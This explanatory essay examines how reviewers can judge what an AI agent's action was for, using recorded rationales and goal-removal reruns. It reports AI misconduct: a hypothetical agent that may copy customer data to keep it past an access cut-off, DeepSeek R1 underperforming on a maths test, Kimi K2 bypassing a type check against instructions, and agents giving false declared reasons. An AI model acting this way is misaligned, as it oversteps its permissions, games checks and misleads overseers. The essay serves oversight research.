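# Recorded rationales and goal-removal reruns as evidence of the purpose of AI actions

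## Why is a later outcome weak evidence of what an AI action was for?

Recorded rationales and goal-removal reruns are two ways to find out why an AI agent took an action. An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model reads its instructions and a record of what has happened so far and writes out a next step, which the software carries out, for instance by running a command or querying a database. Some steps, such as copying a file or keeping a login open, do little by themselves but make a later step possible. These preparatory actions look harmless to whoever approves them, and usually they are. Occasionally, one later serves a goal that nobody had in mind when it was approved, and people then want to know whether the agent took the step for that goal. An action's purpose is the outcome the agent chose it to achieve, not its side effects or later uses, even if those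 turn out to be important.

If an agent copies a file and later uses it for a certain end, that use is weak evidence that it copied the file for that end, even though the inference seems obvious.

### An agent that works in planning cycles

Questions of purpose arise most sharply when several parties handle a plan. In *The open agency model*, Drexler proposes organising large AI tasks so that generative models propose plans, other models criticise and compare them, and separate agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps. In a companion essay, *Role Architectures*, he leaves the choice among plans to humans, with AI systems helping to evaluate and explain. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, which classifies agents by the role left to the user, calls a person in that position an approver, the fourth of five roles from operator to observer. The roles in Drexler's scheme do not require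 separate systems, since he allows that very capable models could fill any or all of them.

The approver sees a description of actions. Drexler counts this as an advantage over a single opaque agent, because the components that execute a plan have to be able to read it, and people often can too. But a description of an action need not include its purpose. For example, a request to copy a table reads the same whatever the copy is for.

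Suppose an agent maintains a company's customer software. In each planning cycle, it proposes a plan, a second system evaluates the plan, a human approves or refuses it, and a third system executes it. In cycle 2, the agent asks to copy the customer table into its own workspace and gives "faster tests" as its reason. Tests on a local copy do finish sooner than tests on the live database, and the human approves the plan. The agent's memory already contains notes that its access to the customer database will end in cycle 6 and that a report on the customers is due in cycle 7. In cycle 7, the agent writes the report from the copy, a use nobody approved. Did the agent request the copy to speed up tests, or to keep the data after its access ended?

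The decision point is the moment in cycle 2 when the agent chose to ask for the copy. Apart from the model's training, only its context could have influenced that choice. The context is all the text the model has before it when it produces its next output, including instructions, plans and the results of earlier commands. It also includes memory, which consists of notes that the agent wrote in earlier cycles and that the software puts back into the context. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, describes a common form of memory, in which agents write down lessons from the outcomes of their runs and read them before later runs. In the example, both notes were in the context at the decision point, so the report could have been the agent's reason for asking for the copy, but the notes do not establish that it was.

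Many models also write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Like all their output, this text is partly random, because at each point the model assigns probabilities to the possible next words and the software draws one. A second run from the same context may therefore contain different reasoning and end in a different action. For this reason, *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a single chain of thought is an inadequate basis for conclusions about what caused a model's decision. It recommends running the model many times from the same point to see how often each output occurs, which is called resampling. The log of cycle 2 records only one run, so it can't show whether the agent would have asked for the copy in ninety of a hundred runs from the same context or in four.

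### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

People who look back on a decision are also prone to two well-known errors. One is hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know how things turned out to overestimate how likely that outcome looked beforehand. In the classic 1975 experiment, described in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of the original article), Fischhoff gave students a short passage about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group of 20 read only the passage. Four other groups of 20 read it with an added sentence that reported one of four possible endings as the true one. Everyone then estimated, from the passage, how probable each ending had been. Students who were told no ending gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2%. False reports also raised the estimates.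 Students told no ending gave a Gurkha victory 21.3%, and those falsely told that it had happened gave it 38.4%. Fischhoff ran the experiment with four different events, and in all 24 comparisons students gave an ending a higher probability when it had been reported as true, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

The students also rated how relevant each fact in the passage was to the outcome, a measurement that bears more closely on questions of purpose. These ratings shifted with the ending. Students who had read of a British victory thought it important that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses", while those who had read of a Gurkha victory thought it rather unimportant. Someone who reads the agent's log after cycle 7 is in much the same position. The notes about the access cut-off and the report may have been two lines among hundreds in cycle 2, but now they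 seem to explain the whole episode.

Trying to ignore a known outcome does not help much. When Fischhoff asked a further 80 students to answer as they would have done without knowing the ending, the average shift was still 9.2 points. His review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports the bias in many settings and finds that warning people about it has no discernible effect, though helping them to reconstruct their past perspective might. Direct replications have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants and an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations, and two failures. In one of the failures, reported in *Hindsight Bias* (2025), Seda and colleagues tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between judgments made with and without the outcome;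 their pooled estimate was 0.12. The size of the effect in this kind of task is therefore uncertain.

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when the person who made it could not have known the outcome. It differs from hindsight bias, which concerns the probability of an event. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 undergraduates a series of medical cases. In one, a 55-year-old man has chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. The students rated the decision itself on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician knew the same things in both versions.

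This result has held up better. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people. Each participant read about only one outcome, with either the physician or the patient making the decision. The decision was rated 1.78 on average after a success and 0.68 after a death. Only 44 participants thought the outcome should not count, and even they rated the decision higher after a success.

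None of these experiments tested judgments about what an action was for, so applying them to purpose requires a further inference, though it seems a plausible one. If the report of cycle 7 looks foreseeable in retrospect, people can easily believe that the agent foresaw it. If the report did some damage, they can even more easily suspect a bad motive.

Having another AI system do the review may not remove the problem. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, told recent models how everyday situations had turned out and asked them to set the outcome aside. In the formal test for hindsight bias, which would have raised the estimates for the reported outcomes, the four model configurations gave slightly lower ones. On a different task, however, Nakayashiki found that models let one chance failure weigh against a record of hundreds of runs.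 Eleven models chose between two tools after seeing a log that showed which was more reliable. The better tool had just failed by chance. When the models had in memory a lesson that the same model had written after that failure, they picked the worse tool in 11.6% of cases, against 0.4% with an irrelevant note instead. The effect was much smaller when the log included an explicit statement that failures were independent of each other, and some of the switching in other cases may have been reasonable caution. Choosing a tool also differs from judging a past decision.

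### What the later use does prove

Reviewers should not ignore outcomes altogether. Baron and Hershey argue that if the judge has all the information the decision maker had, the outcome adds nothing to the evaluation. If the decision maker had information that the judge lacks, the outcome can be a clue to it, and they think this clue is most useful when decision makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators. An agent's purpose is likewise hidden from the reviewer, so the use of the copy in cycle 7 is some evidence about cycle 2, but we still need to work out how strong that evidence is.

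Bayes' rule gives the amount. It compares how often the evidence would turn up if a hypothesis were true with how often it would turn up anyway. The figures that follow are only illustrative. Suppose that a reviewer who knows everything in the agent's context at the decision point, the two notes included, puts the probability that the agent made the copy for the report at 5%. If the agent did make it for the report, there is an 80% chance that it will use the copy that way in cycle 7; plans change, and someone may cancel the report. If the agent made the copy for some other reason, such as the tests, there is still a 30% chance of the same use, because by then the live table is out of reach and the copy is lying there. Then:

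P(copy made for the report, given the later use) = (0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.30) = 0.040 / 0.325 ≈ 0.12

To put the same calculation in whole numbers, suppose 1,000 agents are in this situation. Fifty make the copy for the report, and 40 of them go on to use it for that. The other 950 make it for something else, but 285 of them also end up using it for the report. Of the 325 agents that use the copy for the report, 40, or about 12%, made it for that purpose. The later use more than doubles the probability from 5%, but the odds are still about seven to one that the copy was made for something else.

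The result of this calculation is much more sensitive to the 30% than to the 80%. Raising the 80% to 100% would increase the result only to 15%, while cutting the 30% to 3% would increase it to 58%. So the reviewer should ask how likely an agent with no such plan would have been to use the copy in the same way. For preparatory actions the answer will often be "quite likely", because they make many later actions possible. A convenient copy of a customer table tends to get used, whatever the reason for making it.

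Other facts raise the probability further if they are more likely when the agent wanted the copy for the report than when it wanted it for the tests. Suppose the tests never used the copy, and that this happens in 60% of the cases where the agent wanted the copy for the report and in 10% of the others. That fact is then six times as likely if the copy was for the report, and the probability rises from 12% to about 46%, assuming the two pieces of evidence are independent once the purpose is fixed. It would also be evidence for the report if the copy contained columns that only the report needs, or if the agent had stored it where the routine clean-up of test data would miss it. The evidence would be stronger if the agent had refused a small artificial sample that would have served the tests equally well, and stronger still if its chain of thought in cycle 2 had mentioned the report. Nearly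 all of these facts date from the time of the copy or soon after, so a reviewer could have looked for them without waiting for cycle 7.

This list excludes the damage the report does and the two notes in memory. A leak of customer data makes the episode more serious, but it changes the probability of a purpose only if a leak was more likely given that purpose. The reviewer has already included the notes in the 5%. A reviewer counts them twice if they seem more telling after cycle 7, as the officers' caution did to Fischhoff's students.

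The 5% starting estimate is also unjustified in the example. A more suspicious reviewer who starts at 20% ends at 40% on the same evidence, and nothing that happened in cycle 7 can show which starting estimate was right. Reviewers need evidence from the decision point to judge that. One method is to have the agent state its reason when it asks for approval, and to store that statement before anyone carries out the action. The other is to rerun the model many times from the decision point, with the later goal removed from its context, and see whether it still asks for the copy.

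## What does it mean for an action to have been taken for a purpose?

People usually stop doing something once the result they want is certain to happen anyway. In *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), Ward, MacDermott and colleagues base a definition of intention on this. An agent intended an outcome if another action would be just as good for the agent, supposing it were certain to bring about the same outcome. Alice waters her plants and they grow. She would not want to water them if they were certain to grow anyway, so she waters them to make them grow.

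In another of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car, which it does. Bob would not want to burn the garage if the insurer were going to pay him anyway, so he intended to get the money. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still want the fire because he would still not have the money. The loss of the car was therefore a side effect, even though Bob foresaw and caused it.

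The same test applies to the agent that asked for a copy of the customer table in cycle 2 instead of continuing to test on the live database. If tests on the live database had been certain to run just as fast, an agent that wanted the copy for the tests would have had no reason to ask for it, but one that wanted it for the report would still have asked. If another team had been certain to supply the report's data in cycle 7, an agent that wanted the copy for the report could have done without it, but one that cared only about the tests would still have asked. Neither supposition depends on what the agent later did with the copy.

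An agent can also intend a step toward a further goal, which matters for preparatory actions. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that, to fetch coffee, gets the beans, operates the espresso machine and resists being switched off. It intends each of these steps, since it could skip any that were certain to happen anyway. Likewise, if our agent wanted the copy for the report, it also intended to keep the data past cycle 6, even if it had no other interest in keeping them.

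### The definition in symbols

The definition develops an earlier one by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. They describe an agent by its beliefs and values. The beliefs are probabilities for the ways the world might be and might work. The values are a utility function, which gives a number to each possible outcome. The expected utility of an action is the average of these numbers, weighted by the probabilities.

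Let a be the action that the agent took, a′ an alternative, and Y a set of outcomes. The agent acted to affect the outcomes in Y if two conditions hold. One is the expected-utility condition:

E[U | a] ≤ E[U | a′, with Y as it would be under a]

In words, if the outcomes in Y were going to turn out as they do under a, at least one alternative would be as good as a. The other is the minimality condition. For every smaller set Z that leaves out something in Y, and for every alternative a′:

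E[U | a] > E[U | a′, with Z as it would be under a]

This means that if only some of the outcomes in Y were settled, a would still be better than any alternative. An outcome is part of what the agent was trying to achieve if it belongs to at least one set Y that meets both conditions.

These conditions identify what an agent meant to affect, but not in which direction. A doctor who removes part of a cancerous lung means to affect whether the patient lives, but if the patient dies, the doctor did not intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore added the condition that the intended result is the one with the highest expected utility among those the agent thinks possible.

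Ward and colleagues show that this clause gives wrong answers. In their example, an algorithm recommends videos and is rewarded when the user watches. The user watches anything that is addictive or suits their taste, but sometimes falls asleep with the app running, which is the best outcome for the algorithm. The algorithm cannot make the user fall asleep. Under the 2018 definition, it still intends the user to "watch" only when the user is asleep, and not when it gets an awake user to watch by showing addictive videos.

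The 2024 definition drops the clause and applies the test to particular results in particular circumstances. The test treats a result as certain in only some circumstances, and the minimality condition excludes any circumstance in which the result would have happened whatever the agent did. The definition also replaces the single action with a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. Under this definition, an agent can intend only what it believes it can influence.

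Whether an action was taken for a purpose always depends on the agent's own beliefs. Both papers discuss an old philosophical example in which a man sets out to kill his uncle, loses control of his car on the way and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He wanted his uncle dead, but he did not run over the pedestrian for that purpose. Similarly, if our agent had not connected the copy with the note about its access ending, it did not make the copy to keep the data, however well that purpose would fit the later report.

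### Several reasons and several alternatives

Agents often have more than one reason for an action. In an example from Ward and colleagues, Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. None of these benefits alone would be worth the money to her. The charity also signs her up for its newsletter.

Suppose each of the three benefits is worth 4 to Alice, the newsletter 0, and the money she gives 5. Donating is then worth 12 − 5 = 7. If the people were certain to get help without her, keeping the money would be worth only 4, so she would still donate. The same is true of the other two benefits, so testing one benefit at a time would suggest that she donates for no reason. But if any two of the benefits were certain, keeping the money would be worth 8, so she would not donate. We therefore have to test sets of outcomes. But a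 set that passes the expected-utility condition still passes with the newsletter added, which would make the newsletter one of her reasons. The minimality condition rules this out because the set also passes without the newsletter.

The running example works the same way. In the table, asking for the copy has a value of −1 to the agent, and each outcome it cares about has a value of 3. The numbers are invented.

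| What the agent cares about | Value of asking | Value of not asking | Not asking, if fast tests are certain | Not asking, if the report's data are certain | Not asking, if both are certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tests | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| The report | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Both | 5 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

An agent that cares about both outcomes still asks when only one of them is certain. Its request is overdetermined, meaning that the agent had several reasons for it and might still make it without any one of them. In this example, removing the report from the agent's goals has the same effect as making the report's data certain, because the values of the outcomes add up. With the goal gone, asking is worth 2 and not asking is worth 0. With the data certain, asking is worth 5 and not asking is worth 3, so the difference is 2 in both cases. An agent that still asks after losing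 its goal of writing the report did not need that goal to ask, but the goal may still have been one of its reasons.

American courts face the same problem when an employer had both a lawful and an unlawful reason for a decision. In *Mt. Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle* (1977), a school board had declined to rehire a teacher, citing his call to a radio station about a dress code and his obscene gestures to students. The Constitution protected the call. The lower court had ordered the board to take him back because the call played a "substantial part" in its decision. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this was not enough. Even after the teacher had shown that the call was a motivating factor, the board could win by showing that it would have made the same decision without it. Lawyers call this the same-decision defense, as MTSU's *Mount Healthy City School District Board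 of Education v. Doyle* notes. The Court thus distinguished whether a reason played a part in a decision from whether the decision depended on it.

The answer also depends on which alternatives we compare the action with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He could have taken another job that paid the same and pleased his parents, or no job at all. He took the job both for the money and to impress his girlfriend if we compare it with not working, but only to impress her if we compare it with the other job. Similarly, the agent may have had one reason to ask for a copy of the customer table rather than test on the live database, and another to ask for the full table rather than a small artificial sample. If the sample would have made the tests just as fast, speeding up the tests can explain why the agent asked for local data,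 but not why it asked for real customer records.

Which outcomes count as intended also depends on how finely we divide them. In a variant of the trolley problem, someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a side track, where hitting a man stops it before it kills five others. If a model of the case treats "the trolley hits him" and "he dies" as separate outcomes, the person who diverts the trolley intends the collision but not the death. If the model has only the death, that person intends the death. A reviewer can make the same mistake with the copy by treating "the agent has a local copy" and "the agent keeps the data after its access ends" as one outcome. An agent that wanted faster tests would then seem to have intended to get round the cut-off, although a copy that expired in cycle 6 might have suited it just as well.

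### Intent in criminal law

Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, starts from criminal law, mainly that of the UK. A result counts as intended only if the agent intended it when it acted, whether or not the agent achieved it. Ashton states the definition of direct intent in both the present and past tense to stress that nobody should declare an action intended after the fact if it was not intended at the time.

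The law also treats some side effects of an action as intended. Someone who puts a bomb on a plane to claim the insurance does not want to kill the passengers, but knows that they will almost certainly die if it explodes. Lawyers call this oblique intent, and it can be enough for murder. On the counterfactual account, the deaths are a side effect, like the loss of Alice's car. Purpose corresponds to direct intent, and an agent may be at fault for effects that were not part of its purpose.

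Even Ashton's definition of direct intent is broader than purpose. It covers both results the agent aimed at and results it foresaw and could have made less likely by acting differently. An agent that wanted the copy for the tests, and merely noticed that it would help with the report, could therefore count as having intended it to help with the report. Ashton defends this breadth by saying that courts do the same, since they cannot observe a defendant's thoughts. The definition is too broad for our question because it treats a use the agent foresaw as one it was aiming for.

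Ashton deals separately with results that depend on a later action, such as writing the report. An agent has ulterior intent if it is already committed to taking the later action under the right circumstances. This does not settle what the copy was for, because an agent might be disposed to write the report from any copy it had, and yet have made this copy only for the tests.

### Judging intention from behaviour

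The definition in symbols requires us to know what an agent believes and values, which is difficult to find out for a real AI system. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version. An observer notes what the agent does in a situation, then makes an outcome certain and checks whether the agent's policy changes. If it does, the agent behaviourally intended the outcome. In symbols:

Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M, with Y as it would be under the original policy)

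Here M is the situation and Γ(M) is the policy the agent adopts in it. As before, Y must contain nothing superfluous. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) borrows the definition and describes it as "behavioral rather than mentalistic", which fits this version better than the one based on beliefs and utilities.

The two versions always agree if two assumptions hold. The first is that the agent is robustly optimal, meaning that it picks the policy with the highest expected utility however we change the situation. If such an agent abandons its action once the outcome is certain, the alternative must have become at least as good, which is the expected-utility condition. The second assumption, which Ward and colleagues make to handle ties, is that the agent keeps to its original policy only when that policy is strictly better. Otherwise, if making the outcome certain left the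 action and the alternative equally good, the agent could carry on out of habit, and the behavioural test would miss its intention.

They argue that GPT-4, the OpenAI model they tested, came close enough to robust optimality for the test to be useful, because it adapted to changes in its prompt and handled a wide range of tasks. In their conclusion, they say it is unclear how far this holds for language models. One reason for doubt is that small changes of wording can alter a model's answer, so they had to decide case by case whether a reply had changed in meaning. A single changed reply may also be due to chance, so comparing action rates, the shares of reruns in which the action occurs, is safer. Even then, the model may take the same action for the tests in some runs and for the report in others.

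They first apply the test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. In the usual version, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. Di Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on that version and then put the coin directly in front of it, but the agent carried on to the end of the level. So getting the coin was not, on its own, the agent's reason for going there. An agent trained with coins in many places did not head for the end when the coin was in front of it, so by the behavioural test it did intend to get the coin. In the usual version, both agents would have run to the right.

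The GPT-4 demonstrations are single exchanges. A user who thinks he is having a heart attack asks whether he should chew aspirin, and the model tells him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the user adds that an ambulance is on its way, the model recommends the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that the model's first answer was meant to get him to seek help. In another exchange, the model has instructions to get the user to say "banana". It drops hints about a long yellow fruit, stops when the user mentions a banana unprompted, and continues when the user mentions an apple.

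The test goes wrong in a third case. A user asks GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, and the model does so. When the user adds that he already knows how to make C-4, it refuses. His knowing how to make C-4 is now certain and the model's behaviour has changed, so on a simple reading the model had translated the text in order to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest instead that the model may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Or it may have recognised this from the start, but the explicit mention made it give more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful. If so, they suggest, the model may have intended to instruct the user after all.

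But the added sentence both made the outcome certain and named the explosive. A further prompt could have named C-4 without saying that the user already knew how to make it. If the model had refused that too, its refusal would not have been evidence of why it translated the text the first time. More generally, one altered situation is rarely enough. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a method for judging after the fact whether an agent acted intentionally, which generates situations close to the real one until the evidence supports a conclusion or the method reaches a set limit.

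### Cause and purpose

A goal in the context can change what an agent does without being the action's purpose. Suppose that the note about the report names the customer table, and that the agent could have used any of several tables to speed up its tests. The note may make the agent more likely to choose the customer table simply by mentioning it. Deleting the note would then make the agent request a copy of that table less often, even though it requested the copy only for the tests.

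*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on how to investigate worrying behaviour by AI models, describes a real case in which DeepSeek R1 was given a maths test along with documentation about what would happen to its deployment if it scored too well. Investigators found that the model often read the documentation as an instruction to underperform. In those cases, the passage about the consequences influenced the score, but the model was trying to do as it was told, even though it appeared to be protecting itself.

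In the customer table example, we can separate the two possibilities by leaving the note in place and adding that another team will supply the report's data. An agent that wanted the copy for the report no longer needs it, while an agent that had merely picked up the table's name will probably keep asking, because the name is still there. The added sentence may have other effects, as the mention of C-4 did, so a reviewer would want to try several wordings.

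### Do models have motives at all?

Some doubt that it makes sense to look for a model's purpose. The same post acknowledges that a model may be "split-brained", meaning that it may hold a belief at one point in the text but not at another, or that one internal circuit may drive a behaviour while another represents a negative judgement of it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that changing the context easily changes a model's beliefs, and that models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that language models cannot have the specific intentions that speakers need in order to refer to things and communicate. However, that argument is about what gives words their meaning. An agent might lack such intentions and still act in a way that depends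 on whether it can write a report.

The post replies with a less demanding definition of motivations, as simple, easily described factors that help explain what a model does across a variety of contexts. A motive in this sense need not be a single thing inside the model, or resemble anything a human feels. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* similarly argues that talk of intentions ultimately rests on behaviour, because it predicts what an agent would do in other situations. Philosophers known as interpretationists go further, as *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) explains. They hold that people really have beliefs and desires because these explain human behaviour well, that apples have none because they explain nothing about apples, and that the same standard applies to language models. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have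 a Mind?* considers a model's internal representations as well as its dispositions to act.

The post also describes an investigation of the model Kimi K2 Thinking that shows how the modest definition can be used. The model had to add an automatic type check to a software library and commit its work, but existing errors in the library blocked the commit. In 13% of runs, it violated its instructions by bypassing the check instead of fixing the errors. Its chain of thought often mentioned how much work the fixes would be, which suggested laziness. If laziness was the reason, the model should have bypassed the check less often when there were fewer errors, and it did. Another possible explanation was that the model mistakenly thought it should leave the errors alone. If so, it should sometimes have advised this when asked about the situation in the third person, but it never did.

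The investigators then tested whether the model knew that the developer would disapprove. They let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. If it had something to hide, they expected it to choose a narrow review more often after evading the check. They never saw this pattern, and concluded that the laziness was real but that there was no substantial evidence of misalignment. They added that they could easily be wrong, because the model might have recognised the test or been confused by it.

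"It wanted the copy for the report" is a claim of the same kind. If it is true, the agent should ask less often when someone else will supply the report's data, and it should ask for different things when the report needs different data. If its requests follow neither pattern, the report does not help explain them, and a reviewer has no good reason to call the report their purpose.

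## What does a rationale recorded before approval establish?

The easiest evidence to collect from the decision point is a recorded rationale, the reason that the agent gives with its request and the system stores before the action. In the running example, this would be "faster tests". A reviewer in cycle 7 would then know that the agent gave this reason at the time, rather than thinking of it after writing the report.

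### The Intent Declaration Primitive

*The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) specifies such a procedure down to the individual fields. Before each action, the agent sends a request and a declaration of intent to a control program, the Governing Enforcement Component, which rejects any request without a declaration. The table shows the main fields, filled in for the customer table example.

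| Field | What the agent enters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Requested action | The exact name of the action | Copy customer table |
| Declared goal | Up to 500 characters | Faster tests |
| Type of reasoning | An entry from a list, such as rule, instruction or inference | Inference |
| Description of reasoning | Up to 1,000 characters | Tests finish sooner on a local copy |
| Confidence | A number from 0 to 1 | 0.9 |
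| Need for human judgement | None, recommended or required | Required |

The control program checks that the declaration is complete and matches the agent's credentials. It then cryptographically signs the declaration and adds it to a log that accepts new entries but no changes. It tests the request against the operator's access policy only after this, so the declaration stays in the log even if the policy forbids the action. If the agent has marked human judgement as required, the action waits for a person's decision even if the policy permits it. Once the action has run, the control program logs the result and compares the action with the declaration.

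The specification is an Internet-Draft, not an adopted standard. Internet-Drafts are working documents submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. According to the IETF's *Internet-Drafts*, anyone can write one, and drafts have no formal status. The version described here is dated 24 May 2026. Sato has revised it twice since then, most recently on 30 June, and the latest version expires on 30 December 2026. It is still an individual draft with a single author.

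### What the automatic check compares

Despite the word "intent", in the final comparison the control program only checks whether the name of the requested action matches the name of the action that ran, character by character. It ignores the goal and the reasoning. If the agent asks to copy the customer table and then copies it, the check succeeds whether the agent wanted the copy for the tests or for the report. In cycle 7, the agent would pass again by declaring that it was going to write a report and then writing it.

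The check can also catch mismatches caused by a programming error, by an attacker who takes over the agent after it has submitted the declaration, or by an agent that exploits the gap between declaration and execution to do something else. In the May version, any mismatch halts the session until a person has dealt with it. The June version requires only a warning.

The access policy may not take the goal into account either. In the June version, the list of fields that the control program must pass to the policy includes the type of reasoning and the confidence but not the declared goal. So the policy may not distinguish two agents that request the same action for different purposes, which is Sato's objection to existing systems. An operator can require a confidence of at least 0.8 for a certain action, but unless the operator adds the goal to the list, only a human approver will notice whether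 the copy is for tests or for a report.

Sato allows simple agents to use a reduced form of declaration without a goal or reasons. In the May version, the control program then fills in a placeholder goal, records the reasoning as "unspecified" and enters a confidence of 0.5. A reviewer who overlooked the label on such an entry could mistake the placeholder for a goal the agent had stated. Operators can refuse the reduced form, and Sato recommends this for high-risk actions.

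### Can anyone fabricate the reason afterwards?

Sato claims that in a conforming system it is "structurally impossible" to fabricate intent after the event. Whether this is true depends on who controls the signing key. The draft has three levels of conformance. A system can conform at the lowest level even if its control program is a library inside the agent's own software and the application manages the key. Anyone who controls the application could then sign a backdated declaration. Sato describes the protection against suppressed entries at this level as only "probabilistic". At the middle level, the control program runs separately and the agent cannot reach the key. At the highest level, the key works only inside protected hardware.

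A company that keeps the key from its agent may still have the key itself, and it may also want a better-looking record. FINOS's *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability*, guidance for financial firms from an open-source foundation, therefore distinguishes between making records hard to alter and letting outsiders detect alterations. It warns that logs only the operator can vouch for formally satisfy the EU AI Act's record-keeping rule but weaken its purpose.

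Hash chaining is one of the techniques that FINOS lists. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a text. If each log entry includes the hash of the previous entry, changing the reason recorded in cycle 2 changes every later hash. A company that holds the whole log could recalculate them all. But if it had given the latest hash to an outside party at the end of cycle 2, the recalculated log would not match that hash. Sato's May version requires systems at the two higher levels to register their session records with an outside service, but the June version only recommends this.

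An outside record of this kind prevents anyone from presenting a new reason as the one the agent gave in cycle 2, but the agent could still have given a false reason then. In Sato's sequence, the agent reasons about what to do, looks up the available actions and then submits its request and declaration together. The agent may therefore have made its choice before writing the declaration, which would make the declaration a post hoc rationale even though it precedes the action. For example, an agent that chose to ask for the copy because of the report could then write "faster tests" as its reason, and the log would contain that false reason.

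Sato accepts this in the draft's security considerations, writing that the declaration records intent without verifying it and that a compromised or adversarial agent may misrepresent its reasoning. But elsewhere in the June version, Sato writes: "Reconstructed intent is rebuttable. Committed intent is not." This is too strong. A sound log proves that the agent gave the reason, but other evidence can still show that the reason was false.

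American administrative law also holds agencies to the reasons they gave when they acted. In the Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), the Commission had denied a company's managers equal treatment for shares they had bought during a reorganisation, citing principles that courts had already established. Those principles did not support the order, so the Commission argued in court from its own experience of reorganisations. The Court held that it had to judge the order on the grounds the Commission had originally given. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* (Stack, 2007) points out that courts do not restrict Congress or lower courts in this way.

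The rule stops an agency from substituting better reasons in court, but it does not ensure that the original reasons were sincere. In 2019 the Court concluded that the only reason the Commerce Department had given for adding a citizenship question to the census "seems to have been contrived", as quoted in LexisNexis' *Ross' Rationale for Census Citizenship Question 'Contrived'* (2019).

### A rationale that later events can contradict

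A rationale recorded before approval is of little use if it is compatible with almost anything the agent does later. For example, if an agent makes a copy and gives "faster tests" as its reason, that reason is compatible with deleting the copy after a week or keeping it for years.

FINOS's guidance has four tiers, with more detailed records where the stakes are higher. In the lowest, a firm keeps almost no record of decisions, because a leak would do more harm than the record would do good. The next tier records what happened but not why. In the top two tiers, the agent writes out its reasoning before it uses a tool, and the highest adds the full context and tamper-evident storage. In these two tiers, FINOS also advises firms to record why the agent rejected other options and chose particular settings, and to link related decisions. For the customer table, the settings would include which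 columns to copy and how many customers to include. A link between decisions would let a reviewer trace the report of cycle 7 back to the request in cycle 2.

Keeping these records requires the model to write more text and the firm to store it. The records may also be incomplete, because some providers hide their models' internal reasoning. FINOS says that firms using such models cannot fully reach the highest tier.

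Sato's declaration has no separate fields for rejected alternatives, an end date or expected later uses. But the agent can put them in the description of its reasoning, where the following version of the rationale would easily fit:

> The goal is to shorten the nightly tests, which take 50 minutes on the live database. I expect only the test suite to read the copy. I will delete the copy, and anything derived from it, at the end of cycle 4. I rejected the live database because it is too slow, and the artificial sample because it has no misspelt addresses, which the tests need. The copy would be unnecessary if the sample included such addresses.

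Unlike "faster tests", this commits the agent to claims that a reviewer can check.

| Part of the rationale | Later finding that would contradict it |
|---|---|
| Expected use | The tests never read the copy, or another program does |
| End date | The copy, or a file derived from it, still exists in cycle 5 |
| Rejected alternatives | The tests do not need misspelt addresses, or run just as fast on the live database |
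| When the copy would be unnecessary | Someone adds misspelt addresses to the sample in cycle 3, and the agent still keeps the copy |

The last row applies the definition of purpose from the previous section. If the agent's only purpose for the copy was to run the tests, it should stop seeking the copy once the artificial sample serves them equally well. A reviewer can wait to see whether this happens or rerun the model to find out. The approver can check the rejected alternatives before agreeing to anything, by running the tests on the artificial sample.

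The end date makes it harder to hide the other purpose. An agent that wants the data for a report in cycle 7 cannot delete all of it in cycle 4. It must miss the deadline, ask for an extension or make another copy, and the reviewer could notice any of these.

These findings do not all carry the same weight. An agent may miss a deadline simply because it forgot. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the copy outlasts its end date in 70% of the cases where the agent wanted it for the report and in 20% of the others. A reviewer who started at 5% would then put the probability that the copy was for the report at:

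(0.05 × 0.70) / (0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.20) = 0.035 / 0.225 ≈ 0.16

That is still low, but the reviewer learns it in cycle 5, when there is time to delete the copy or ask the agent about it. With the original rationale, nothing would have looked wrong until cycle 7.

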